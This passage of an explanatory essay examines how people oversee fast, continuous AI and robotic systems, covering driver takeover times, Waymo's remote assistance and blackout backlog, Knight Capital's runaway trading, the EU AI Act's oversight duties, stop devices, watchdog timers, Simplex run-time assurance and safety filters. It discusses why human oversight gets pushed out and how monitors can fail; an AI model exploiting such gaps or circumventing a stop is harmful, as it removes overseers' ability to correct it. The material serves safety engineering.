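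The answer depends on the observer's choices, but not all choices are equally good. Karnofsky's line suits an engineer who wants to know whether a person can catch mistakes. It does little to distinguish continuous systems from one another, though, since nearly all of them execute what they compute. They vary much more in the length of their horizons and the breadth of their tasks, from a hearing aid to a robot that runs a household, so Drexler's and Aguirre's criteria distinguish them better. The causal test is a useful check on both, because a system that adapts while it runs may come to have a broader task or a longer horizon than it had when it was assessed.

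### When a planner drives the reflexes

All four tests depend on knowing which system to examine, and that is less clear for a layered robot like Figure's Helix 02. Taken alone, its balancing network resembles cruise control, since it does one thing, looks a fraction of a second ahead, and has a frozen policy. The slow model at the top never moves a motor and only passes a list of numbers to another network. That output doesn't make it a tool under Karnofsky's test, because he meant a tool that reports its calculation for a person to consider.

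Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar division in reinforcement learning. An *actor* chooses actions by following the scores of a *critic*, which learns to predict how much reward each action will bring. If the effects of actions change while the critic is held fixed, the actor behaves as before. The critic does adapt, but only to make its predictions accurate. Someone who modelled the critic as the only agent would conclude that nothing in the system is trying to influence the world. But together the two parts choose actions to get reward, as a diagram that merges them into one agent shows. The same mistake is possible with the humanoid's layers, though they aren't an actor and a critic.

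Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may count as part of the person or part of their surroundings. For a layered robot, the boundary has to include everything from the instruction to the motors, because that whole chain, with the goal near the top, determines what happens in the kitchen. Bengio and colleagues consider a lasting record essential to pursuing a goal. In a basic robot policy, that record is just the instruction, which anybody with access to the software can read or delete. A planner that generates its own next instruction takes over writing that record.

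Adding a planner can therefore change the classification of a machine whose lower layers stay exactly the same. The dishwashing robot was a bounded service with one strong property. Put a capable general model in charge of it for a month, with the order to look after the house, and it has an open-ended task, general abilities and hands. Drexler expected people to yield fast tactical decisions to machines much more readily than strategic ones, and in this arrangement the strategic ones go first to whatever sits on top. (GPT-Live could change in the same way without its users noticing, if OpenAI swapped the background model.)

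Aguirre's preferred design, which also has layers, would combine narrow components, some of them opaque, into a system that is general and capable only as a whole, with people able to monitor how the parts work together. Whether that is a tool depends mostly on the top layer and on who can overrule it. An old cooling controller may have years of good records, but from a time when the building's managers set its objective. If a language model starts to set that objective, the records still show that the pumps respond correctly, but they are not evidence of how the model will direct them.

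## Can a person approve or correct each action in time?

A person has time to check each change when a cooling controller adjusts a few set points every five minutes, but not when a humanoid computes new joint targets every five milliseconds. Whether people can keep Karnofsky's safeguard of looking at the result before it takes effect therefore depends partly on how fast they can review it.

### Reaction times and tick rates

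A person who is waiting for a light takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when it comes on. Most useful responses are slower, because the person first has to work out what has happened and choose what to do. Researchers have measured these slower responses most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves under some conditions. When such a car reaches the limits of its software, it alerts the driver, who may be watching a film and must then take over.

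Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on these handovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They count takeover time from the alert to the driver's first deliberate input, which usually means turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. In one analysis they summarise, of 520 cases, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds across all cases. Car makers' reports of 1,143 takeovers give a lower average of 1.14 seconds, but many of those drivers were probably testers who expected to step in.

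The table shows how many outputs some of the systems described earlier produce while a person responds.

| System | Time between outputs | Simple reaction (0.25 s) | Average takeover (2.72 s) | Slowest average takeover (19.79 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma controller on TCV | 0.1 ms | 2,500 | 27,200 | 197,900 |
| Balancing network in Helix 02 | 1 ms | 250 | 2,720 | 19,790 |
| Joint targets in Helix | 5 ms | 50 | 544 | 3,958 |
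| Full-duplex voice model, 80 ms frames | 80 ms | 3 | 34 | 247 |
| Camera model, one decision a second | 1 s | 0 | 2 | 19 |
| Cooling controller | 5 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody could approve each output of the first four systems in time. A person could in principle approve each of the camera model's decisions, but would have to watch the pan themselves to do so. Only the cooling controller leaves enough time for a person to think about each action before approving or rejecting it.

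Some drivers take much longer than average to take over from an automated car, so a car that allows only the average takeover time gives many drivers too little. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when the alert was a sound or a vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing a visual task other than driving. Takeover times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer.

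Liang and colleagues found that drivers perform better with more time to respond, but worse when they get far more than they need, partly because they can mistake a very early alert for a false alarm. Giving everyone 20 seconds therefore wouldn't solve the problem. The researchers suggest that the car predict how long each driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer.

Some cars on the road give the driver far less time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* describes tests of two cars in situations that their steering software couldn't handle. One alerted the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before the car left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both times are about a fifth of the average takeover time, so the alerts can only help a driver who is already watching the road with their hands near the wheel.

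### What a person costs a fast process

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* turns these delays into an economic argument. It relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, which holds that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to dominate. Suppose a machine needs time *m* to compute an action and a person needs time *h* to approve it. The whole process takes *h* + *m*, and even an infinitely fast machine could speed it up by a factor of no more than

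(*h* + *m*) / *h*

The essay gives the example of a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Improving the program can at most double the speed of its decisions, while a competitor without an overseer has no such limit.

For a robot, the person accounts for nearly all of the delay. If a policy takes 80 milliseconds to compute a movement and a person takes 2.72 seconds to approve it, the two steps take 2.80 seconds. Making the computation instantaneous would speed up the process by only 3%, whereas removing the person would make it 35 times faster. The scene would also have changed by the time the person approved the movement, and late corrections can make a control loop unstable.

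The argument is much weaker for slow processes. An operator who took a minute to check each new setting for a cooling plant would still finish well within the five-minute cycle. Google's operators stopped checking anyway because it took too much effort, so effort can limit human oversight even when there is enough time.

The essay adds that a person can also lower the quality of decisions. In "advanced chess", where a person and a chess program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they picked among moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, wins came increasingly from mistakes by the opposing human, some as trivial as a misclick. But a chess program and its human partner share a goal that the rules define exactly. Being worse than a robot at planning movements doesn't make a person worse at checking whether it is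 about to do something its owner wouldn't want.

### Fast decisions for machines, slow ones for people

Drexler accepts that competition will push people out of fast decisions, such as those in missile guidance and financial trading, which his 2019 report calls *tactical*. *Strategic* decisions have higher stakes, less urgency and vaguer criteria. He argues that people can use an AI's ability in these decisions without handing over control, because "if AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options." Leaders can choose among those options at their own pace, and in an emergency they can scan the list and choose by instinct.

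He also distinguishes making a strategy quickly from carrying it out quickly. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, but the strategy provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice. He thinks events will rarely require people to rethink a whole strategy faster than they are able to, especially if they have had excellent advice beforehand. He expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless someone forces them out, because handing over increasingly high-level decisions would bring growing risks for shrinking benefits.

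The distinction is sound for a single decision, but less reliable when thousands of small decisions have the combined effect of a large one that nobody made.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, is the standard example of a system acting too fast for people to correct it. On 1 August 2012 it had new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers and old code on the eighth. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through. In 45 minutes Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm. That is about 1,500 trades a second. Engineers tried to fix this by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which spread the fault to them. Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion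 in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold, and lost more than $460 million.

Each of those trades was tactical in Drexler's sense, but whether to take positions worth nearly $7 billion is a strategic question, and nobody at Knight had considered it. The essay on tool AI treats the loss as a consequence of fast trading, because a firm that trades fast and profitably can't keep many people in the loop, and the few it keeps struggle to find a fault before the losses mount.

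The timing partly supports Drexler, though. People were far too slow to stop any single trade, but the total took 45 minutes to build up, and a person can shut a system down in much less time. Knight had no running total that would trigger a halt, though a limit would have been easy to set in advance. Tactical decisions can therefore add up safely if somebody knows beforehand which total matters and measures it. That is harder for an assistant that speaks up dozens of times a day and might slowly change what its user buys or believes, because no instrument measures the cumulative change.

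### Setting goals and watching

People who no longer approve each action can still choose the system's goals at their own pace, before a session or between ticks. The TCV physicists compiled their targets before each discharge, and building managers wrote down limits for the cooling system. But if a goal is mistaken, the system keeps acting on it at machine speed until somebody notices the results.

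A person can also watch and step in when something goes wrong, but people do this badly, particularly when the machine works well. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the 1940s, after radar operators had missed submarines late in their watches. He had people watch a pointer that moved one step a second and occasionally jumped two. In a two-hour session, they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

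Results from driving are similar. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent volunteers cars for a month, some of which could steer within their lane while the driver supervised. By the end of the month, drivers using this feature were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. Once they had got used to it, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. The group was small, and hands on the wheel are only a proxy for attention.

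In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, which is twice the average takeover time. The safety driver's one task was to watch, and for most of the trip she had not had to do anything else. She had been looking at her phone on and off throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact and took hold of the wheel only as the car hit the woman.

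Xiaomi's safety staff stood beside two humanoids for eight hours and reportedly never had to step in. After a shift like that, they would find the next one harder to supervise. Heavy workloads also weaken supervision. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions signs that the US Air Force, short of people to oversee its drones, was slowly turning its human overseers into rubber stamps.

### When the vehicle sends the question

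The third job doesn't require continuous watching. The machine works alone until it meets something unclear, then sends a question to a person. The person takes the role that Google Maps has with its users, and does no work until a query arrives.

Operators of driverless vehicles call this *remote assistance*. Aurora (2026), a self-driving lorry company, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described it in letters to US senator Edward Markey. According to Waymo's letter, the car's software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if it could proceed with confidence. An assignment system passes the request to a free agent trained for that type of request. The agent may only have to say whether the car is clean, or may draw a path around an obstacle. The answer arrives within seconds on average, and the agent is then free for another request.

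The car stays in control of the driving while it consults a human agent. It resolves most of its questions before the agent answers, and it can reject the answer. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking an agent's suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Agents play no part in avoiding collisions because there is too little time to consult them. If no answer comes, Aurora's lorry is designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

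Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The typical one-way connection delay was 150 milliseconds to the American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines. Both delays are small compared with the seconds an agent needs to look and respond.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that none of the seven companies it covers would disclose how often people help their vehicles. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether a fleet consults people as an occasional precaution or depends on them. This finding is more important than the delays, though Markey's office thought the delays mattered more. It noted one-way delays between 100 and 300 milliseconds and no federal standard for them. Most of the companies ruled out remote driving,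 but Tesla said its operators may steer a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

The person's answer can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that met a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. The bus was loading children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Michigan. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

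The Senate report cites this case as evidence against the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and mentions a slow connection as a possible cause. A slow connection is an unlikely cause because both the car and the bus were standing still. The car had correctly stopped before the person's wrong answer led it to proceed. That answer might have done no harm if the software had required stronger evidence to override its own stop, but the board hasn't yet published its finding on the cause.

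### The evening the requests piled up

A few dozen people can serve thousands of cars only because the cars rarely need help at the same moment. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a human agent and waited for the answer before crossing.

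As an invented example, suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 140 a minute. At 120 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. If demand rises by a third, to 160, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After 20 minutes it holds 400 cars, and the newest will wait nearly three minutes. Each waiting car also blocks a lane, which slows the traffic around it and can make other cars stop too.

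Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. A spike in requests had created a backlog, which "in some cases" delayed responses and added to congestion. Waymo didn't give the number of stalled cars in the post, and its representative declined to give it at a state hearing on 9 January, citing trade secrets. The representative said there had been a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

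Waymo (2026) reported the figures three weeks later in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area, and the fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. The car resumed driving itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or others had to retrieve it after the rest. Requests began to far exceed their normal volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

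Waymo reported no notable trouble in the first hours in its filing, but Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, said at a March hearing that problems with the cars began almost immediately. Her staff made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, as The Voice of San Francisco reported. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand, which is consistent with the remaining 4% in Waymo's filing. It also says that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's filing mentions only two cars that emergency workers had to move.

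The city's account also contains an error, describing more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis when there were 1,593 stops by at most 829 cars. Some of those stops were due to ordinary congestion, not dark traffic lights. Waymo's explanation of the cause holds up, but its early statements greatly understated the effects. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the incident an "operational management failure".

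Like Knight's trades, the waits were small individually but had a large combined effect. Stopping at a dark junction until someone confirms is sensible for one car, but hundreds of cars doing so took up road space in a city during an emergency. Some robotaxis blocked others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats every car as independent. As with Knight, people had most of an hour after the requests surged to notice the combined effect.

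Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, and it can now mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", the company's Chinmay Jain said, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). One person now makes a single decision for the region instead of thousands about individual junctions, much as Drexler would recommend. The drawback is that a car that misjudges a dark junction no longer gets help from a person.

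People on the street also correct self-driving cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police officers' hand signals. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) adds that California had barred the cars from its freeways earlier that month after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. An officer's raised hand is about the quickest correction a person can give a moving car, but it works only if the software recognises it and gives it priority over the car's own plan.

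### What the law asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
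- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is the remote identification of people by their faces or other bodily features, where in most cases at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That works when results can wait a few minutes. Being able to override or reverse single outputs is little use in a continuous system running at 200 ticks a second, because the robot has already moved. A person can still interrupt the whole system, but it must stop "in a safe state", which matters particularly for a walking robot, and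 engineers have an established practice of designing stop devices for moving machines.

The duty to stay aware of automation bias is the weakest item. Mackworth's observers knew what they were looking for and still missed more of it as time passed. Another article requires the organisation using a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This helps prevent misunderstanding but does less to prevent boredom.

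The EU has postponed Article 14, which was to apply from August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and the safety components of heating or electricity networks, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. Cars fall under separate approval rules, which need only take the article's requirements into account, and ordinary voice assistants aren't high-risk. Article 14 therefore doesn't directly apply to many of the systems that act fastest around people.

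A stop button also works only if the system doesn't circumvent it. Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail a task rather than get around a rule to complete it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

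## What keeps a moving machine within limits when nobody is asking it anything?

Builders of lawnmowers, cranes and factory robots add devices that limit or stop a machine without a request, because there may be nobody there to press a stop button. Together, these devices can do much of what a query does. A query starts the computation, specifies what the person wants, marks the end, and leaves a person to decide what to do with the result.

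### Permission that runs out

Many lawnmowers have a bar along the handle that the user has to hold down to keep the blade turning. Engineers call this a *hold-to-run* control. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires one on self-propelled machines that a driver steers on foot, and when somebody has to run a dangerous part of a machine with its guard off.

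A hold-to-run control lets a machine run only while a person holds it, so the person renews permission at every moment instead of giving it once, as with a query. The same control starts and stops the machine, and it stops it more reliably than an ordinary switch because nobody has to remember to turn it off. A mower stops when its user lets go and walks away, whereas a forgotten thermostat keeps operating. However, somebody has to stand holding the control, which is reasonable for mowing a lawn but not for an eight-hour factory shift.

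People who program industrial robots hold a three-position switch that lets the robot move only when it is in the middle position. A frightened person may let go or clench their hand, and either stops the arm. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition adds a fast mode for checking a program and makes the three-position switch compulsory in that mode. The standard's "reduced speed" is at most 250 millimetres per second, at which an arm moves about 6 centimetres in the quarter of a second that a simple human reaction takes.

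A *watchdog timer* relies on a regular signal instead of an operator's hand. One device sends a short message many times a second, and each valid message resets a countdown timer in the other device to a fixed value. If the timer reaches zero, the machine stops, whatever the reason for the silence, so silence is not ambiguous as it is with a camera assistant.

Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, tested a watchdog on a small humanoid robot, a Unitree G1, as it carried cubes between two stations on a conveyor. A safety controller outside the robot sent it messages over a wireless network. The researchers broke this link in four ways, three times each, such as by switching off the wireless access point. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

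The timeout has to be long enough to allow for a few lost messages, or the robot will keep stopping unnecessarily. But the robot keeps moving until the timeout expires. The Siemens team's limit was 192 milliseconds, in which a robot moving at one metre per second would travel 19 centimetres.

A watchdog timer stops the machine when commands stop arriving, as the end of a query otherwise would. It checks that the sender is still running but not whether its commands make sense, so it never expires if a faulty program sends bad commands at regular intervals.

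### Three ways to stop

A sensor triggers a *protective stop* automatically, whereas a person who sees danger has to press an *emergency stop*. In the Siemens cell, the sensor is a light curtain, a set of invisible beams across the open side of the work area. When someone walks through and interrupts a beam, the safety controller signals the robot to stop.

The European Union treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute, which makes sense because people react slowly and are poor at monitoring machines. Its regulation also gives stop controls priority over start controls. Releasing the emergency button must not restart the machine. Once stopped, even a machine that normally runs continuously has to wait for a person to restart it deliberately, which is something like waiting for a query.

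Engineers divide stops into three categories, according to what happens to the power.

| Stop category | What the machine does | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once, then coasts or brakes mechanically | Off |
| 1 | Brakes under control, then loses power | Off |
| 2 | Brakes under control and holds its position | On |

A Category 0 stop is the easiest to trust because no software has to work after the power is cut. Siemens publishes a reference design for an emergency stop that uses two monitored switches to cut the power. Ding and colleagues give its estimated rate of dangerous failures as 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 15,000 years of continuous running. Losing power is safe for most industrial machines. For example, a robot arm on a fixed base has brakes that hold it in place, and a conveyor stops.

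### Limits on space, force and speed

Limits restrict a machine the whole time it is working, whereas a stop ends the work. Limits set in advance what the machine may not do, whatever its instruction or policy produces, so they specify some of what a query would otherwise have to. Either a mechanical block or safety software can keep an arm from swinging into a walkway.

Other limits make contact less dangerous. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 limits the force and pressure on 29 regions of the body. It distinguishes *quasi-static* contact, in which the robot traps a hand against something, from *transient* contact, in which the hand can bounce away.

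*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how engineers turn a force limit into a speed limit. They treat the body part as a spring with stiffness *k*, and the robot may carry no more energy into the collision than the spring can absorb before the force reaches its limit *F*. The maximum speed is then

*v* = *F* / √(*k* × μ), with 1/μ = 1/*m*(robot) + 1/*m*(body part)

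Suppose the limit is 200 newtons, the stiffness is 50,000 newtons per metre, and the effective masses of the arm's moving part and the body part are 5 and 20 kilograms. Then μ is 4 kilograms and the arm may move at no more than 0.45 metres per second. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why robots that work in contact with people tend to be light and slow.

### How far away a person has to be

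A faster robot has to stop before anyone reaches it. Under *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors measure the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and the robot must slow down or stop if the distance falls below a protective minimum. ISO published the formula for this minimum in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 took it over and moved it into an annex, Annex L, which ISO (2025) lists as normative, meaning that it is part of the standard's requirements and not just advice. With constant speeds, the formula is

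*S* = *v*(person) × (*T*(react) + *T*(stop)) + *v*(robot) × *T*(react) + *B* + *C*

*T*(react) is the time the system takes to detect the person and order a stop, and *T*(stop) is the time the robot takes to stop. *B* is the distance the robot travels while braking. *C* allows for measurement errors and how far a hand can reach in before the sensors detect it. The person keeps walking throughout, so the formula multiplies their speed by the sum of the two times.

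In this example, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the standard value for designing light curtains, and a robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop and travels 0.15 metres while braking, and the allowances add 0.2 metres. The table compares a sensor that reacts in 0.1 seconds with a human supervisor who needs 1.6 seconds to notice the person and press a button.

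| Part of the distance | Sensor, 0.1 s | Human decision, 1.6 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 1.9 = 3.04 m |
| Robot moving before it brakes | 0.10 m | 1.60 m |
| Robot braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Total** | **1.09 m** | **4.99 m** |

With a sensor, the robot needs to keep just over a metre from people, but with a human supervisor it needs to keep five metres away. The supervisor in this example reacts faster than the average driver taking over from an automated car. Instant braking would reduce the five-metre distance by only 0.63 metres.

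If the robot with a sensor slows to the standard's reduced speed of 0.25 metres per second, it stops in 0.075 seconds and the minimum distance falls to about half a metre. It can therefore keep working as someone approaches if it slows down in proportion.

The formula assumes that the person may walk straight at the robot at full speed. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) argues that assuming a constant human speed makes robots stop when they don't need to. The paper's controller also uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and robot would get during an emergency stop. A version that adjusted the robot's speed and limited its detours followed the planned path with a mean error 63% smaller than the other version's.

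ISO 10218 applies only to workplaces that the public can't enter. It excludes consumer products and service robots used around the public, so it doesn't cover household humanoids or the robots in the Shanghai convenience store.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Distance and force limits don't depend on how the robot chooses its movements. Engineers have extended this idea to controllers that are too complex to prove safe. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described an architecture called Simplex in an article entitled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to Crenshaw (2008), it combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to deep learning and lists its three parts:

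- a high-performance controller, which does the job well but comes with no guarantee;
- a simple controller, which may do the job badly but keeps the system out of danger;
- a *safety monitor*, which checks at every tick whether the high-performance controller may stay in charge and otherwise hands over to the simple one.

The same idea works for ordinary software. A fast sorting program may contain an undiscovered bug. A short program can check that the fast program's output is in order and contains all the original items, and if the check fails, a slow but proven program can sort the list again. A robot can't undo a movement, so its monitor has to hand over control while the simple controller can still prevent an accident.

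Suppose a wheeled robot driven by a neural network approaches a wall at its top speed of 2 metres per second. A monitor checks the robot ten times a second and can hand control to a simple controller that only brakes. The controller brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so the robot needs 1 metre to stop, and it covers 0.2 metres between checks. The monitor can therefore leave the network in charge as long as the wall is at least 1.2 metres away. Below that, it has to switch to the braking controller, because by the next check the robot might be less than a metre away and unable to stop in time. The rule uses only the robot's distance and speed, so it doesn't depend on how the network works.

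In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) call a state safe only if some available control can keep the system within its limits from then on. Their example of an unsafe state is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not yet hit anything but can no longer avoid a collision.

Hobbs and colleagues use *run-time assurance* as the general name for such systems, and their main example comes from military aviation. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit told the pilot to pull up, and an instructor in another aircraft radioed him three times to recover. Around the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took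 control and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, a little over three seconds from impact at the rate it had been falling.

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) contains no machine learning, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). It monitors the aircraft's position relative to the ground, and when it intervenes, it always rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot is the complex controller that nobody could verify. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s.

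A monitor like this checks each output before it takes effect and can reject it, which is the fourth job of a query and the one that was hardest to find in a continuous system. The monitor is a rule that people wrote in advance, so it covers only the harms they thought to include. Auto GCAS, for example, keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground but cannot detect that the pilot is flying to the wrong airport.

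### Can the safety case ignore the policy?

Run-time assurance is meant to let engineers prove only the monitor and the simple controller safe. A laboratory could then retrain a robot's main controller, such as a large neural network, every month without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend having some confidence in the main controller.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that nobody had stated precisely when this promise holds, and that a common way of certifying such systems breaks it. This could happen if engineers measure how often the monitor's camera misses an obstacle while the old policy is driving, then switch to a new policy that takes the robot closer to glass or into darker corners. The measured rate may be wrong for the new policy because the same monitor now meets different situations.

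The other difficulty is choosing when to hand over. Engineers can prove that the simple controller will recover the robot from some set of states, called its *region of attraction*. If the proven region is much smaller than the true one, the monitor takes control too early and the clever controller is rarely used. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) therefore uses several simple controllers and works out the safe region while the robot is running, according to the robot's circumstances. The method was tested on a path-following mobile robot, in two simulators and then on a physical robot. It kept the robot safe despite deliberately introduced faults and the mistakes of a controller that had learned by imitation.

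### Correcting each command

A Simplex monitor either leaves the complex controller alone or replaces it. A *safety filter* instead changes each command as little as it can. Many filters use a *control barrier function* *h*, a number that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. At every tick the filter requires that

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α × *h*

*h* may therefore shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If the condition always holds, *h* never falls faster than an exponential decay, so it never becomes negative.

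For a robot hand near a vase, *h* could be the distance between them minus a margin of 5 centimetres. With α = 2 per second, the hand may approach at up to 1 metre per second when *h* is 50 centimetres, at up to 0.4 metres per second when *h* is 20 centimetres, and not at all when *h* is zero. If the policy commands 0.6 metres per second towards the vase when *h* is 20 centimetres, the filter reduces that to 0.4 and leaves any sideways movement unchanged. If the obstacle is instead a person's arm moving towards the hand at 0.5 metres per second, with *h* still at 20 centimetres, the hand must back away at 0.1 metres per second or faster.

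The filter has to apply this condition to more than the hand, since the elbow can also hit things. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) applies it to hundreds of points across the arm and any object it is holding. At each tick, a small optimisation program finds the joint speeds closest to the policy's that satisfy the condition at every point. *VLPSA* computes *h* from depth camera and laser scanner data. *h* is zero on every surface the sensors detect and positive in the free space between, much like the temperature in an evenly heated room whose walls are kept at 0 degrees.

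The map takes time to compute, and a filter using an old map responds to where obstacles used to be. A map with a 1-centimetre grid across the whole workspace took 262 milliseconds to process on a powerful graphics card. Wilkinson and colleagues used a 3-centimetre grid for most of the space and a 1-centimetre grid around the task, which took 8.5 milliseconds. On their real arm, the policy ran 10 times a second, the map updated 40 times a second, and the filter corrected commands 150 times a second. The arm could therefore respond to a moving obstacle well before the policy had produced a new plan.

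### How well filters work around learned policies

Wilkinson and colleagues tested safety filters around π0.5, a vision-language-action model, without retraining it. They ran each method 1,600 times on a simulated benchmark with fixed obstacles. Agarwal's *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) also tested a filter around π0.5 without retraining it, but used a moving obstacle and protected the gripper, wrist and forearm with five virtual ellipsoids.

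| Test | No collision: policy alone | No collision: with filter | Task done without collision: policy alone | Task done without collision: with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacles, simulated (Wilkinson) | 23.1% | 91.2% | 18.3% | 52.1% |
| Moving obstacles, simulated (Agarwal) | 34.4% | 72.7% | 29.4% | 50.4% |
| Moving obstacle, real arm, 16 runs each (Agarwal) | 5 runs | 13 runs | n/a | n/a |

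The filters prevented most collisions in every test. With fixed obstacles, the filter also raised the share of tasks the robot finished from 49.1% to 55.5%, because some collisions would have ended the attempt. But in the tasks where the target object varied, the robot finished 39% of its attempts with the filter and 49.5% without it. The policy kept directing the arm to pick up objects that the filter prevented it from touching, since the filter changes the arm's movement but not the policy's goal.

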